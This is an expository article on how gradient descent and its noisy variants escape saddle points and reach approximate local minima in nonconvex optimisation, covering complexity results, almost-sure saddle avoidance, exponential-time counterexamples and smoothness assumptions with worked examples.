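# How Noisy Gradient Descent Finds Approximate Local Minima

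## Saddle points, curvature and what counts as an approximate local minimum

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking repeated small steps in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Together with its stochastic variants, it is the standard way to train neural networks. In that setting the function is the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data, and the variables are the network's parameters, which may number in the millions or more. Optimisation theorists have long understood how gradient descent behaves on convex, bowl-shaped losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Their slope can be zero at points that are not minima, and gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero. Theorems from 2015 onwards show that small random perturbations move it past such points quickly, provided the loss curves downward there in at least one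 direction.

### Slope and curvature

Write f for the loss and x for the vector of its d parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. One step of gradient descent (GD) is

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t),

where the step size η is a positive number. If the gradient is zero the step is zero, and mathematicians call such a point stationary. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, sort stationary points into three kinds. At a local minimum, no point within some small distance has a lower loss. At a local maximum, no nearby point has a higher one. Every other stationary point is a saddle point.

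The second derivatives help to tell these apart. They form a d × d matrix, the Hessian ∇²f(x), whose eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss in different directions. Moving a short distance t from a stationary point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about λt²/2. If the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is negative, a short move along its eigenvector therefore lowers the loss, even though the slope is zero. A stationary point with λ_min < 0 is called a strict saddle, a term that by convention also covers local maxima with negative curvature.

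A function of two single numbers x and y shows all of this:

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which is zero at three points: the origin, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its Hessian is diagonal, with eigenvalues 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, ±1) the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the loss curves upward in every direction and both points are minima, with loss −1/4. At the origin, where the loss is 0, they are 1 and −1. The loss rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis, so the origin is a strict saddle. One step of GD with η = 1/2 moves from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1495), towards the saddle in x and away from it in y. If GD starts exactly at the origin, it never moves.

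The theorems also need two constants that limit how fast slope and curvature can change. A function is gradient Lipschitz with constant ℓ if ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ ℓ‖u − v‖ for all points u and v. It is Hessian Lipschitz with constant ρ if ‖∇²f(u) − ∇²f(v)‖ ≤ ρ‖u − v‖ for all u and v, where the matrix norm is the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues on the strip |y| ≤ 1 lie between −1 and 2, so ℓ = 2 works there. The entry 3y² − 1 changes at rate 6y, which is at most 6 in size on the strip, so ρ = 6 works too. No finite constants work on the whole plane, because 3y² grows without bound, but GD with η = 1/2 stays in the strip if it starts there.

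### Why theorists do not ask for a minimum

Finding the global minimum, the lowest point of all, is NP-hard for nonconvex functions in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) trace this result to Murty and Kabadi in 1987. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems for which nobody has one. Most work on general smooth losses therefore has a weaker goal. For example, in *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^{-7/4}) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Hermant, Aujol and colleagues (2026) look only for a point where the gradient is small.

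Finding a local minimum, like finding a global one, is too hard in general, and functions of one variable begin to show why. The functions x³, x⁴ and −x⁴ all have first and second derivatives equal to zero at x = 0, but zero is a minimum of x⁴, a maximum of −x⁴, and neither for x³. The gradient and Hessian therefore cannot distinguish the three cases. With one variable, higher derivatives settle the question, but with many variables there may be no quick way to settle it.

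Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, showed that checking whether a given point is a local minimum of a polynomial takes polynomial time up to degree three but is strongly NP-hard from degree four on. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the coefficients are small numbers. Checking only that the gradient is zero and that no Hessian eigenvalue is negative takes polynomial time at any degree.

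The hard cases look harmless. Take a polynomial in which every term is a product of two squared variables,

p(x) = Σ M_ij x_i² x_j²,

for some symmetric matrix M. Its gradient and Hessian both vanish at the origin. If p is negative at some point, then shrinking that point towards the origin by a factor t multiplies p by t⁴ and leaves it negative. So the origin is a local minimum exactly when p is never negative anywhere, and deciding that from M is a problem Murty and Kabadi proved NP-hard.

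*On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) uses graphs to show why testing for a local minimum is hard. Let A be the matrix that records which vertices of a graph share an edge, I the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. Set M = k(A + I) − J and p(x) = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ². Then p is never negative exactly when the graph has no set of more than k vertices without an edge between any two of them. With two vertices, k = 1.5 and an edge joining them, p = ½(x₁² + x₂²)², and the origin is a minimum. Without the edge, p = ½x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + ½x₂⁴. This equals −t⁴ at x₁ = x₂ = t, so the origin is no longer a minimum, though the gradient and Hessian there are zero in both cases. Finding the largest set of unconnected vertices in a graph is NP-hard, and a fast test for local minima would solve it.

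For a quadratic function over a bounded region with flat sides, Ahmadi and Zhang showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimum, or even a point reasonably near one, unless P = NP. Searching for some other local minimum that is easy to recognise therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty in this case.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every smooth function, but a particular loss may have structure that makes the problem much easier.

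### Second-order stationary points

What remains is the part of the definition that a computer can check. At every local minimum the gradient is zero and no Hessian eigenvalue is negative. Theorists turn this necessary condition into the target, and since an algorithm that runs for finitely many steps rarely lands on an exact zero, they allow a tolerance ε:

- A first-order stationary point has ∇f(x) = 0. An ε-first-order stationary point has ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε.
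- A second-order stationary point has ∇f(x) = 0 and λ_min ≥ 0. An ε-second-order stationary point has ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√(ρε).

Setting the curvature tolerance to √(ρε) makes its units consistent with those of the slope tolerance, so that one number, ε, controls both. In the theorems, an "approximate local minimum" means an ε-second-order stationary point.

Under this definition, an approximate local minimum need not be near a true one, however small ε is. For example, zero is a second-order stationary point of x³ even with ε = 0, although the function decreases without bound to the left of zero.

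The two notions coincide when every stationary point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle, because any stationary point with non-negative λ_min must then be a local minimum. The two-variable example satisfies this condition, but x³ does not, because λ_min is zero at its only stationary point. Some neural networks also fail it. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports in its literature review that linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but deeper ones also have non-strict saddles, for example where all weights are zero.

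Once we allow a tolerance, the strict saddle property needs numerical thresholds. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) required at least one of three conditions to hold at every point: the gradient has norm at least ε; λ_min is at most −γ; or the point lies within δ of a local minimum, and all the Hessian's eigenvalues are at least α throughout the ball of radius 2δ around that minimum. A point with a small gradient must therefore either have a direction of clearly negative curvature or lie near a local minimum where the function curves upward in every direction. The running example satisfies this on the strip |y| ≤ 1 with ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and α = 1.

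How small ε must be depends on the function. In the example ρ = 6, so the curvature condition is λ_min ≥ −√(6ε), and for ε = 0.01 the bound is about −0.245. The gradient is below 0.01 only at points within about 0.01 of the origin or of one of the minima. Near the origin λ_min is about −1, so those points fail the curvature condition. The points that pass have |x| ≤ 0.01 and |y| within about 0.005 of 1, so they are very close to a minimum.

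A larger ε loosens both conditions at once:

| ε | Lowest curvature allowed, −√(6ε) | Points on the y-axis that pass (within the strip) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.245 | \|y\| ≥ 0.995 |
| 0.1 | −0.775 | \|y\| ≥ 0.946 |
| 0.2 | −1.095 | \|y\| ≥ 0.879, and also \|y\| ≤ 0.209 |

Once ε reaches 1/6, √(6ε) reaches 1 and the saddle qualifies as an approximate local minimum. That tolerance is coarse for this function, since it is nearly half of the steepest slope along the y-axis inside the strip, which is about 0.385. In general, a strict saddle whose most negative curvature is −γ fails the test only if ε < γ²/ρ. If the curvature at the origin were −0.1 and ρ were still 6, ε would have to be below 0.0017 to exclude the saddle. The guarantee therefore rules out shallow saddles only when ε is very small, which takes more iterations.

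Adding the curvature condition does not put the problem in a harder class. Kontogiannis and colleagues review recent proofs that, without constraints on x, finding an ε-first-order stationary point and finding an ε-second-order one are both complete for PLS, a class of problems that one can attack by a sequence of small improving steps. Completeness means that each is as hard as any problem in the class. This hardness result concerns algorithms that must stay fast as ε becomes exponentially small. Both problems are manageable if the number of steps may grow in proportion to a power of 1/ε.

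### How the question arose

The idea that noise dislodges a process from an unstable equilibrium predates its use in machine learning. In 1990 Robin Pemantle proved, under fairly mild conditions, that a certain kind of noisy process has probability zero of converging to such a point. Pemantle (2006), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, presents the one-dimensional case along with many related results. A probability-zero result does not establish how long the escape takes, which is what one needs to know for an algorithm.

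The definition with ε goes back to Nesterov and Polyak (2006), in *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*. They used a single number to measure how far a point is from satisfying the second-order conditions. With its free parameter set to ρ, this measure is the larger of √(‖∇f(x)‖/ρ) and −2λ_min/(3ρ). Requiring it to be at most √(ε/ρ) gives ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −1.5√(ρε), which is today's definition apart from the factor of 1.5. Their method escapes strict saddles, but at every step it uses the full Hessian, which has d² entries, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters.

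*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) got machine learning researchers interested in saddle points. Dauphin and colleagues used results from statistical physics about random functions of many variables to argue that saddles were the real obstacle in training, rather than the poor local minima that many people then worried about. As a rough picture, suppose each Hessian eigenvalue at a stationary point is positive or negative with even odds. A local minimum needs all of them to be positive, so minima become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. In these random functions, almost all stationary points with high loss are saddles, and the few minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. The flat region around a saddle slows gradient descent so much that a researcher watching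 the loss may think training has reached a minimum.

Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on shrunken images, using Newton's method to look for stationary points. As predicted, the points they found at higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues.

That evidence has not held up well. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, ran a similar search 100 times on a small network. Only 14 per cent of the runs ended at a likely stationary point. Another 28 per cent got stuck in gradient-flat regions, where the gradient is not zero but the Hessian is nearly zero in the gradient's direction, which is enough to stall a Newton-type search. The rest reached neither. The same relation between loss and negative curvature appeared when the researchers plotted the flattest points from all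 the runs, even though most of those points were not stationary, so the 2014 plot may well have shown gradient-flat regions too. The likely stationary points, by contrast, had few negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network whose parameters are all zero.

Their networks were also tiny, and there is other evidence for the importance of saddles. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) computes the number and position of saddles exactly in a simplified model of unsupervised learning, and supports the view of Dauphin and colleagues that saddles are abundant and may be an important obstacle. Networks that start from very small weights also seem to pass from one saddle to the next, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sharp drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but describes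 the question as open for deeper networks over the whole of training. So saddles do affect training in some settings, but how much of the difficulty of training a large network comes from them is much less clear than the 2014 paper made it sound. The escape theorems hold whether a loss has many saddles or few.

Ge and colleagues proved the first of those theorems to bound the time needed. Their method uses only gradients, and adds a random vector of length one to each stochastic gradient before multiplying by the step size. They proved that on functions with their strict saddle property, it comes close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the other parameters of the problem. They applied it to tensor decomposition, a problem in statistics whose symmetries produce exponentially many minima and saddles. Jin and colleagues put the 2015 bound's dependence on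 the dimension d at d⁴, which is 10²⁴ when d is a million.

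## Gradient descent without added noise

Adding a random vector at every step gives the user another quantity to tune, and the first time bound for a method of this kind grew steeply with the dimension. Plain GD may not need the noise. In the running example, it converges to the saddle from inside the strip only if y starts at exactly zero, which almost never happens when the starting point is chosen at random.

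*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that the same holds for smooth functions in general. Suppose f has continuous second derivatives and an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, η is below 1/ℓ, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Then the probability that GD converges to any given strict saddle is zero.

### Why a random start is enough

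The quadratic case contains most of the idea. Let f(x) = ½Σλᵢxᵢ², which has a saddle at the origin if some λᵢ are positive and others negative. Each GD step multiplies the i-th coordinate by 1 − ηλᵢ. With η < 1/ℓ, this factor is between 0 and 1 when λᵢ is positive and greater than 1 when λᵢ is negative. GD therefore converges to the saddle only if every coordinate with negative curvature starts at exactly zero. Those starting points form a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, which has zero volume, so a random start misses it with probability one.

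A general loss is only approximately quadratic near a saddle, and a random start may be far from it. Lee and colleagues deal with the first difficulty by treating one step of GD as a map, g(x) = x − η∇f(x). The derivative of g is the matrix I − η∇²f(x), which has at least one eigenvalue above 1 at a strict saddle, so g stretches small displacements along the corresponding eigenvector. The centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, then guarantees a neighbourhood B of the saddle and a smooth surface through the saddle, with fewer than d dimensions, such that any trajectory that stays in B forever lies on the surface. The surface may be curved, but it has zero volume, just as the flat subspace does.

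The proof runs GD backwards to cover starting points far from the saddle. A trajectory that converges to the saddle must enter B at some step T and remain there, so it lies on the surface from step T onwards. GD therefore carries every bad starting point onto the surface after some number of steps. The condition η < 1/ℓ ensures that g has an inverse. If g sent two points u and v to the same place, then u − v would equal η(∇f(u) − ∇f(v)), whose length is at most ηℓ‖u − v‖, which is less than ‖u − v‖ unless u = v. The inverse is also differentiable, and a differentiable map cannot turn a set of zero volume into one with positive volume. Taking the surface back by T steps therefore gives a set of zero volume for each T, and the union of these countably many sets also has zero volume.

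In the running example, the surface is the x-axis. With η = 0.1, the backward steps add lines far outside the strip, such as y = √11, from which a single step lands exactly on the axis. The gradient changes too fast there for the theorem to apply, but these lines also have zero area.

### Which conditions matter

The last step of the proof works only for countably many saddles, because an uncountable collection of zero-volume sets can have positive volume. Losses with symmetries can have curves of saddles, which are uncountable. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, extended the proof to this case. The neighbourhood B around one saddle also contains the saddles close to it, and countably many such neighbourhoods can cover them all. One of their examples is 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, which has a line of strict saddles at (½, w, 1 − w).

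They also weakened the smoothness condition, requiring the gradient to be Lipschitz only on an open convex region that GD never leaves. They illustrated this with the running example, using η = 1/12 on the box |x| < 1, |y| < 2, where no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 11. For η = 0.1, the narrower box |y| < 1.5 works. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended the argument to several related methods, including coordinate descent, which updates a few variables at a time.

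The limit on the step size is mostly unnecessary. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2025) proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every positive η, with no Lipschitz condition on the gradient. To show that some values of η can fail, they built a smooth function of two variables that equals (x₁² − x₂²)/2 near the origin, where it has a strict saddle, and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 at distances above 2. At those distances the gradient at x is x itself, so a step with η = 1 lands on the saddle from every such point. Changing η slightly prevents this.

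Avoiding saddles doesn't guarantee convergence to a minimum, however. Unless x starts at zero, GD with η = 2 on the running example flips x between two values forever, so it converges to neither the saddle nor a minimum. Lee and colleagues needed extra conditions to guarantee that a limit exists, such as a bounded trajectory on an analytic loss (one that a power series describes near every point). If every saddle is also strict, the limit is almost surely a local minimum.

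The strictness assumption is necessary. On f(x) = x³, GD with η = 0.1 moves from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.553, and converges slowly to the non-strict stationary point at zero. The same happens from every starting point between 0 and 10/3, so a random start has a substantial chance of ending there.

### How long the escape takes

None of this bounds the number of steps. In the running example with η = 0.1, one step takes y to 1.1y − 0.1y³, so y grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step while it is small. GD needs 139 steps to increase y from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5, a factor of 500,000, because ln(500,000)/ln(1.1) is about 138 and the cubic term slows the last steps a little. If x starts at 0.8, the loss falls from 0.32 to below 0.001 in the first 28 steps, then stays within 0.001 of zero until step 112, when it still has about 0.25 to fall.

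Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, proved that GD still almost surely avoids strict saddles when its step sizes follow a schedule that falls to zero. Earlier proofs don't cover this case because the stretching at the saddle fades as the steps shrink. Shrinking the steps also makes escape much slower. If the k-th step has size 1/k, then while y is small, K steps multiply it by (1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/K) = K + 1. Getting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 then takes more than 500,000 steps instead of 139.

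With a constant step size and a single saddle, long delays are rare. Starting ten times closer to the x-axis adds only about 24 steps, and if the starting y is uniform between −1 and 1, the chance of starting within 10⁻⁶ of the axis is one in a million. *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) shows more generally that GD leaves a ball of radius ε around a strict saddle in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), as long as it starts with a large enough component along the directions of negative curvature.

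GD escapes slowly when it loses most of that component before reaching the saddle. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, first illustrate this with a long slope leading down to a saddle. With η = 1/4, each step on the slope moves GD forward by one unit and halves its distance from the centre line. At the saddle, each step multiplies that distance by 1.5, so a slope of length R delays GD by about 1.7R steps. An exponentially long delay would need an exponentially long slope, and Du and colleagues accept that nobody would start training so far away. Their main construction uses other saddles, instead of a long slope, to shrink the distance.

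### A chain of saddles

Take two constants L > γ > 0 and a function of two variables made of three pieces:

- On the square where x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, f = −γx₁² + Lx₂², with a saddle at (0, 0).
- For x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, f = L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂², with a saddle at (2, 0).
- For both variables between 1 and 3, f = L(x₁ − 2)² + L(x₂ − 2)², with a minimum at (2, 2).

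GD starts in the first square and leaves when x₁ reaches 1. Each step there multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2ηγ and x₂ by 1 − 2ηL, so if GD leaves after t₁ steps, x₂ has been multiplied by (1 − 2ηL)^{t₁}. At the second saddle, x₂ must grow, and each step multiplies it by 1 + 2ηγ. Making up for the earlier shrinkage takes at least (L/γ)t₁ steps, so passing both saddles takes at least ((L + γ)/γ)t₁ steps in total.

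With a third variable and a third saddle, x₃ shrinks throughout the time GD spends at the first two. The total time again grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ, and it does so for each further saddle in a chain of d. The actual factor approaches this minimum only when the step size is very small.

The delays build up quickly. Take L = e ≈ 2.718 and γ = 1, and let η = 1/(4L), so that a shrinking variable halves at each step and a growing one increases by about 18 per cent. If GD starts with all variables at 0.5 and passes from one quadratic piece directly to the next, the steps it spends at each saddle are:

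| Saddle | Steps to leave it | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 128 | 158 |
| 4 | 653 | 811 |
| 5 | 3,334 | 4,145 |

With this step size, each wait is about 5.1 times as long as the one before, well above the minimum factor of 3.72. In double-precision arithmetic, GD would never leave a sixth saddle. After 4,145 halvings, the sixth variable would be far below the smallest positive number the computer can store, so the computer would round it to zero. A random push that set the variable to 0.01 at any of these saddles would let GD escape in 28 steps.

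The three-piece function has jumps where the pieces meet, and its saddles lie on the edge of the region. Du and colleagues remove the jumps by inserting smooth polynomial pieces that contain no stationary points. They then reflect the function in every coordinate, which puts the saddles in the interior and produces 2^d minima, and extend the result to the whole of space. GD starts at a uniformly random point of the cube [−1, 1]^d. The theorem has two halves:

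- With probability one, GD with η ≤ 1/ℓ stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d.
- With probability at least 1 − e^{−d}, perturbed gradient descent (PGD), which adds a small random vector when the gradient is small, comes within any chosen ε of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The size of f and the constants ℓ and ρ grow at most polynomially in d, so the slowness doesn't come from an extremely steep or sharply curved function. It affects almost every starting point in the cube. GD also fails to reach a weaker target, an ε-second-order stationary point, within exponential time for some ε that shrinks only polynomially with d.

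For L = e and γ = 1, the values in the proof, the lower bound on the number of steps is about 3.72^{d−1}. It is 191 for d = 5, about 136,000 for d = 10 and above 10¹⁶ for d = 30. At a million steps per second, the d = 30 case would take more than a thousand years. The bound holds for every step size up to 1/(2L), so it is lower than the totals in the table.

Du and colleagues also ran both methods on the function with d = 5 and d = 10 for several values of L, always with η = 1/(4L). PGD converged faster in every run. In plots of the loss against the number of steps, each saddle appeared as a flat stretch. For GD, each stretch was longer than the previous one by a fixed factor, which increased with (L + γ)/γ. For PGD, the stretches stayed roughly the same length. These runs test the calculation on the function built for it, so they are not evidence about how GD behaves on other losses.

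### How much the counterexample proves

The theorem rules out a polynomial time bound for randomly started GD that holds on all functions of this smoothness. It does not establish how often real losses resemble the construction. To resemble it, a loss must have a chain of saddles, each of which strongly contracts the directions GD will need to escape the later ones.

Chains of saddles do seem to occur when networks start from very small weights. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), if the network is still too simple to fit the data when GD leaves one saddle, GD approaches another at a lower loss. Experiments on deep networks have shown several plateaus in a row, which makes successive saddles realistic but doesn't establish that the time GD spends near each one grows exponentially.

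Another limitation is that the minima lie outside the region where GD starts. The starting cube extends from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, while the minima have coordinates of about ±10.9. Du and colleagues argue that this is common in practice, since random starts concentrate in a thin shell and training often ends outside it. Their result also covers Gaussian and other starting distributions, but they rescale the function to suit each one. They leave open whether GD can be this slow when the minima lie inside the starting region, though they expect a similar construction to work.

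GD does well without noise on some problems with more structure. Du and colleagues cite a proof that GD with a reasonable random start stays away from all the saddles and converges efficiently when computing the square root of a matrix. Lee and colleagues mention an experiment in which GD reached a local minimum from all 100 random starts on phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases.

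GD can be slow even on simple networks. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) considers networks with one unit per layer and no nonlinearity, which just multiply their input by k weights. GD from a random start can need a number of steps exponential in the depth k, because the derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others, which can be tiny when k is large. This loss is more natural than Du and colleagues' chain, although the network is still much narrower than those people train.

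### Schedule-free methods

Practitioners rarely use plain GD with one fixed step size, and the avoidance argument needs care when a method carries extra variables. Schedule-free methods are a recent example. They replace the usual plan for changing the step size during training with a running average of past points. The basic version keeps three points, x, y and z:

y_k = (1 − β)z_k + βx_k

z_{k+1} = z_k − η∇f(y_k)

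x_{k+1} = (1 − c_{k+1})x_k + c_{k+1}z_{k+1}

The method computes gradients at y, and x is normally the trained model. The constant β is often 0.9, and the simplest averaging weight is c_k = 1/k.

Chae and Kim (2026) found in *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* that the usual proof of saddle avoidance fails because of the method's first step. Each pair (y, x) determines the next, so the method moves in a 2d-dimensional space, where the starting pairs that lead to a strict saddle have zero volume. But c₁ = 1, so after one step x₁ = z₁ and y₁ = x₁. Even if the initial model is random, the pair then lies in the d-dimensional set where y = x. This set also has zero volume, so it could in principle consist largely of pairs that lead to a strict saddle.

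Chae and Kim remove the problem by adding a random vector to z₁ once. The vector can come from any distribution with a density, however small its variance. They proved that, for η < 1/ℓ, the perturbed method almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle. They took the perturbation idea from *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions* (2017), which studies methods with momentum, where each step also carries over part of the previous one. Chae and Kim regard the original difficulty as an artefact of the first averaging weight, and they do not show that the unperturbed method converges to saddles.

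Their avoidance result, like that of Lee and colleagues, does not bound how long plain GD takes to escape saddles, and perturbing the starting point once would not give such a bound. The starting point on Du and colleagues' chain is already random, but while GD is near the early saddles, it shrinks the random variation in the directions it needs to escape the later ones. PGD escapes quickly because it adds new randomness when it reaches each saddle.

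## What each smoothness assumption contributes

A continuous Hessian is enough to prove that GD almost never converges to a strict saddle. A bound on the number of steps also needs the constants ℓ and ρ. The gradient constant ℓ limits how large a step GD can safely take and determines how much that step lowers the loss. The Hessian constant ρ determines how far the negative curvature at a saddle extends, and therefore how much the loss falls when an algorithm leaves the saddle.

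### Three Lipschitz conditions

These two conditions are easily confused with a third, a Lipschitz loss. A loss is Lipschitz with constant G if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ G‖u − v‖ for all u and v, which for a differentiable loss means that the slope never exceeds G. A Lipschitz gradient limits the curvature, so the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between −ℓ and ℓ wherever the Hessian exists. A Lipschitz Hessian limits how fast the curvature changes. Ge and colleagues call it a third-order condition, because it holds whenever the third derivatives exist and are bounded.

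None of the three implies another, as some functions on the whole real line show:

| Function | Lipschitz loss? | Lipschitz gradient? | Lipschitz Hessian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | Yes, G = 1 | No | No |
| x²/2 | No | Yes, ℓ = 1 | Yes, ρ = 0 |
| x³ | No | No | Yes, ρ = 6 |
| −x\|x\|/2 | No | Yes, ℓ = 1 | No |
| sin x | Yes, G = 1 | Yes, ℓ = 1 | Yes, ρ = 1 |

The standard theorem for PGD, due to Jin and colleagues, needs a Lipschitz gradient, a Lipschitz Hessian and a loss with a finite lower bound. (Stochastic methods can also use a Lipschitz condition on the gradient from each random sample.) The theorem doesn't need a Lipschitz loss, which would exclude even x²/2. The lower bound is necessary because f(x) = −x has ℓ = ρ = 0, yet its slope is −1 everywhere, so GD never reaches a flat point. Common training losses such as the squared error are never negative, so they satisfy this condition.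 In 2015 Ge and colleagues made the stronger assumption that |f(x)| ≤ B everywhere for some constant B, which also excludes x²/2.

As in Panageas and Piliouras's theorem, the conditions need to hold only on a region that GD never leaves. *Second-order methods for nonconvex optimization with complexity guarantees* (Wright, 2020) assumes them on an open set containing every point whose loss is no higher than at the start. GD with η ≤ 1/ℓ stays among those points because the loss never rises along a step. If GD starts at (0.8, 0.1) in the running example, these points all have |y| < 1.59, and ℓ = 6.6 and ρ = 9.6 satisfy the conditions there.

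In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) treat a more useful loss in a similar way. They approximate a low-rank matrix M by a product UUᵀ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in the entries. This loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in U, so no smoothness constants hold for all U. But in the region ‖U‖² < Γ, where Γ is at least the largest singular value of M, the constants ℓ = 8Γ and ρ = 12√Γ hold. They also show that gradient descent, even with perturbations, keeps U within a region of this kind.

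Some losses have no such region, and researchers have studied weaker conditions for them. Gratton (2025), in *A Fast Newton Method Under Local Lipschitz Smoothness*, notes that a global Hessian bound fails for simple polynomials and exponentials. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) reports that many machine learning losses have neither a Lipschitz gradient nor a Lipschitz Hessian.

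### The descent lemma and the first-order rate

Suppose the gradient is ℓ-Lipschitz, and consider a move from x to x + p. After a fraction s of the move, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most ℓs‖p‖. Adding up the effect of this difference along the whole move gives at most ∫₀¹ ℓs‖p‖² ds = (ℓ/2)‖p‖², so

f(x + p) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·p + (ℓ/2)‖p‖².

A GD step has p = −η∇f(x_t). Substituting this gives

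f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².

If η ≤ 1/ℓ, the factor in brackets is at least ½, and the result is the descent lemma:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².

Arora and Khodak (2017), in *New Directions in Theoretical Machine Learning*, emphasise that this holds without convexity. GD also lowers the loss when η is between 1/ℓ and 2/ℓ, though the guaranteed decrease shrinks to zero as η approaches 2/ℓ. Above 2/ℓ, GD can diverge. On f(x) = ℓx²/2, for instance, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it.

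In the running example, ℓ = 2 on the strip |y| ≤ 1. At (0.8, 0.1) the squared length of the gradient is about 0.65, so the lemma guarantees that a step with η = 1/2 lowers the loss by at least 0.162. The actual decrease is 0.246.

Ge and colleagues' extra assumption that the loss is bounded is a strong one. If the loss always lies between −B and B, no step can lower it by more than 2B. By the lemma, a step with η = 1/ℓ lowers it by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2ℓ), so the gradient norm can never exceed 2√(ℓB). A bounded loss with a Lipschitz gradient is therefore also Lipschitz.

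A bound on the number of steps follows by adding up the decreases. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step with η = 1/ℓ lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2ℓ). The loss can fall by at most f(x₀) − f* in total, where f* is its lowest value (or greatest lower bound). GD must therefore reach an ε-first-order stationary point within

2ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps. The dimension d does not appear, so the bound is the same for ten parameters and ten million. It guarantees only that GD visits such a point at least once, but one can find it by checking the length of the gradient at every step.

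Jin and colleagues state this classical result without the factor of 2, as ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε², which has the right order of growth but is slightly too small. *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method* (2021) proved a rate that no analysis can improve for step sizes up to 1/ℓ, and Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos (2024), in *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent*, extended the exact analysis to every constant step size below 2/ℓ. At η = 1/ℓ, the worst case is about (4/3)ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps. The derivation above gives 2 instead of 4/3 because it uses only the upper limit on the curvature, ℓ, and ignores the lower limit, −ℓ. Increasing η to about 1.15/ℓ gives the best guarantee in the 2021 analysis, but saves less than 3 per cent of the steps.

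These are worst cases, and GD is often much faster. Suppose GD starts at (0.8, 10⁻⁶) in the running example, with η = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. The bound is 22,800 steps, but GD needs only 7, because x halves at every step and y is still tiny. The point it reaches is next to the saddle, but it still meets the first-order guarantee.

### Why the Hessian must exist and be continuous

Excluding the saddle requires a condition on λ_min, and so requires second derivatives. A Lipschitz gradient does not guarantee that these exist everywhere. For example, the function −x|x|/2 equals x²/2 to the left of zero and −x²/2 to the right, and its gradient −|x| is Lipschitz. The gradient is zero at x = 0, but the second derivative jumps there from 1 to −1, so λ_min is undefined at that point.

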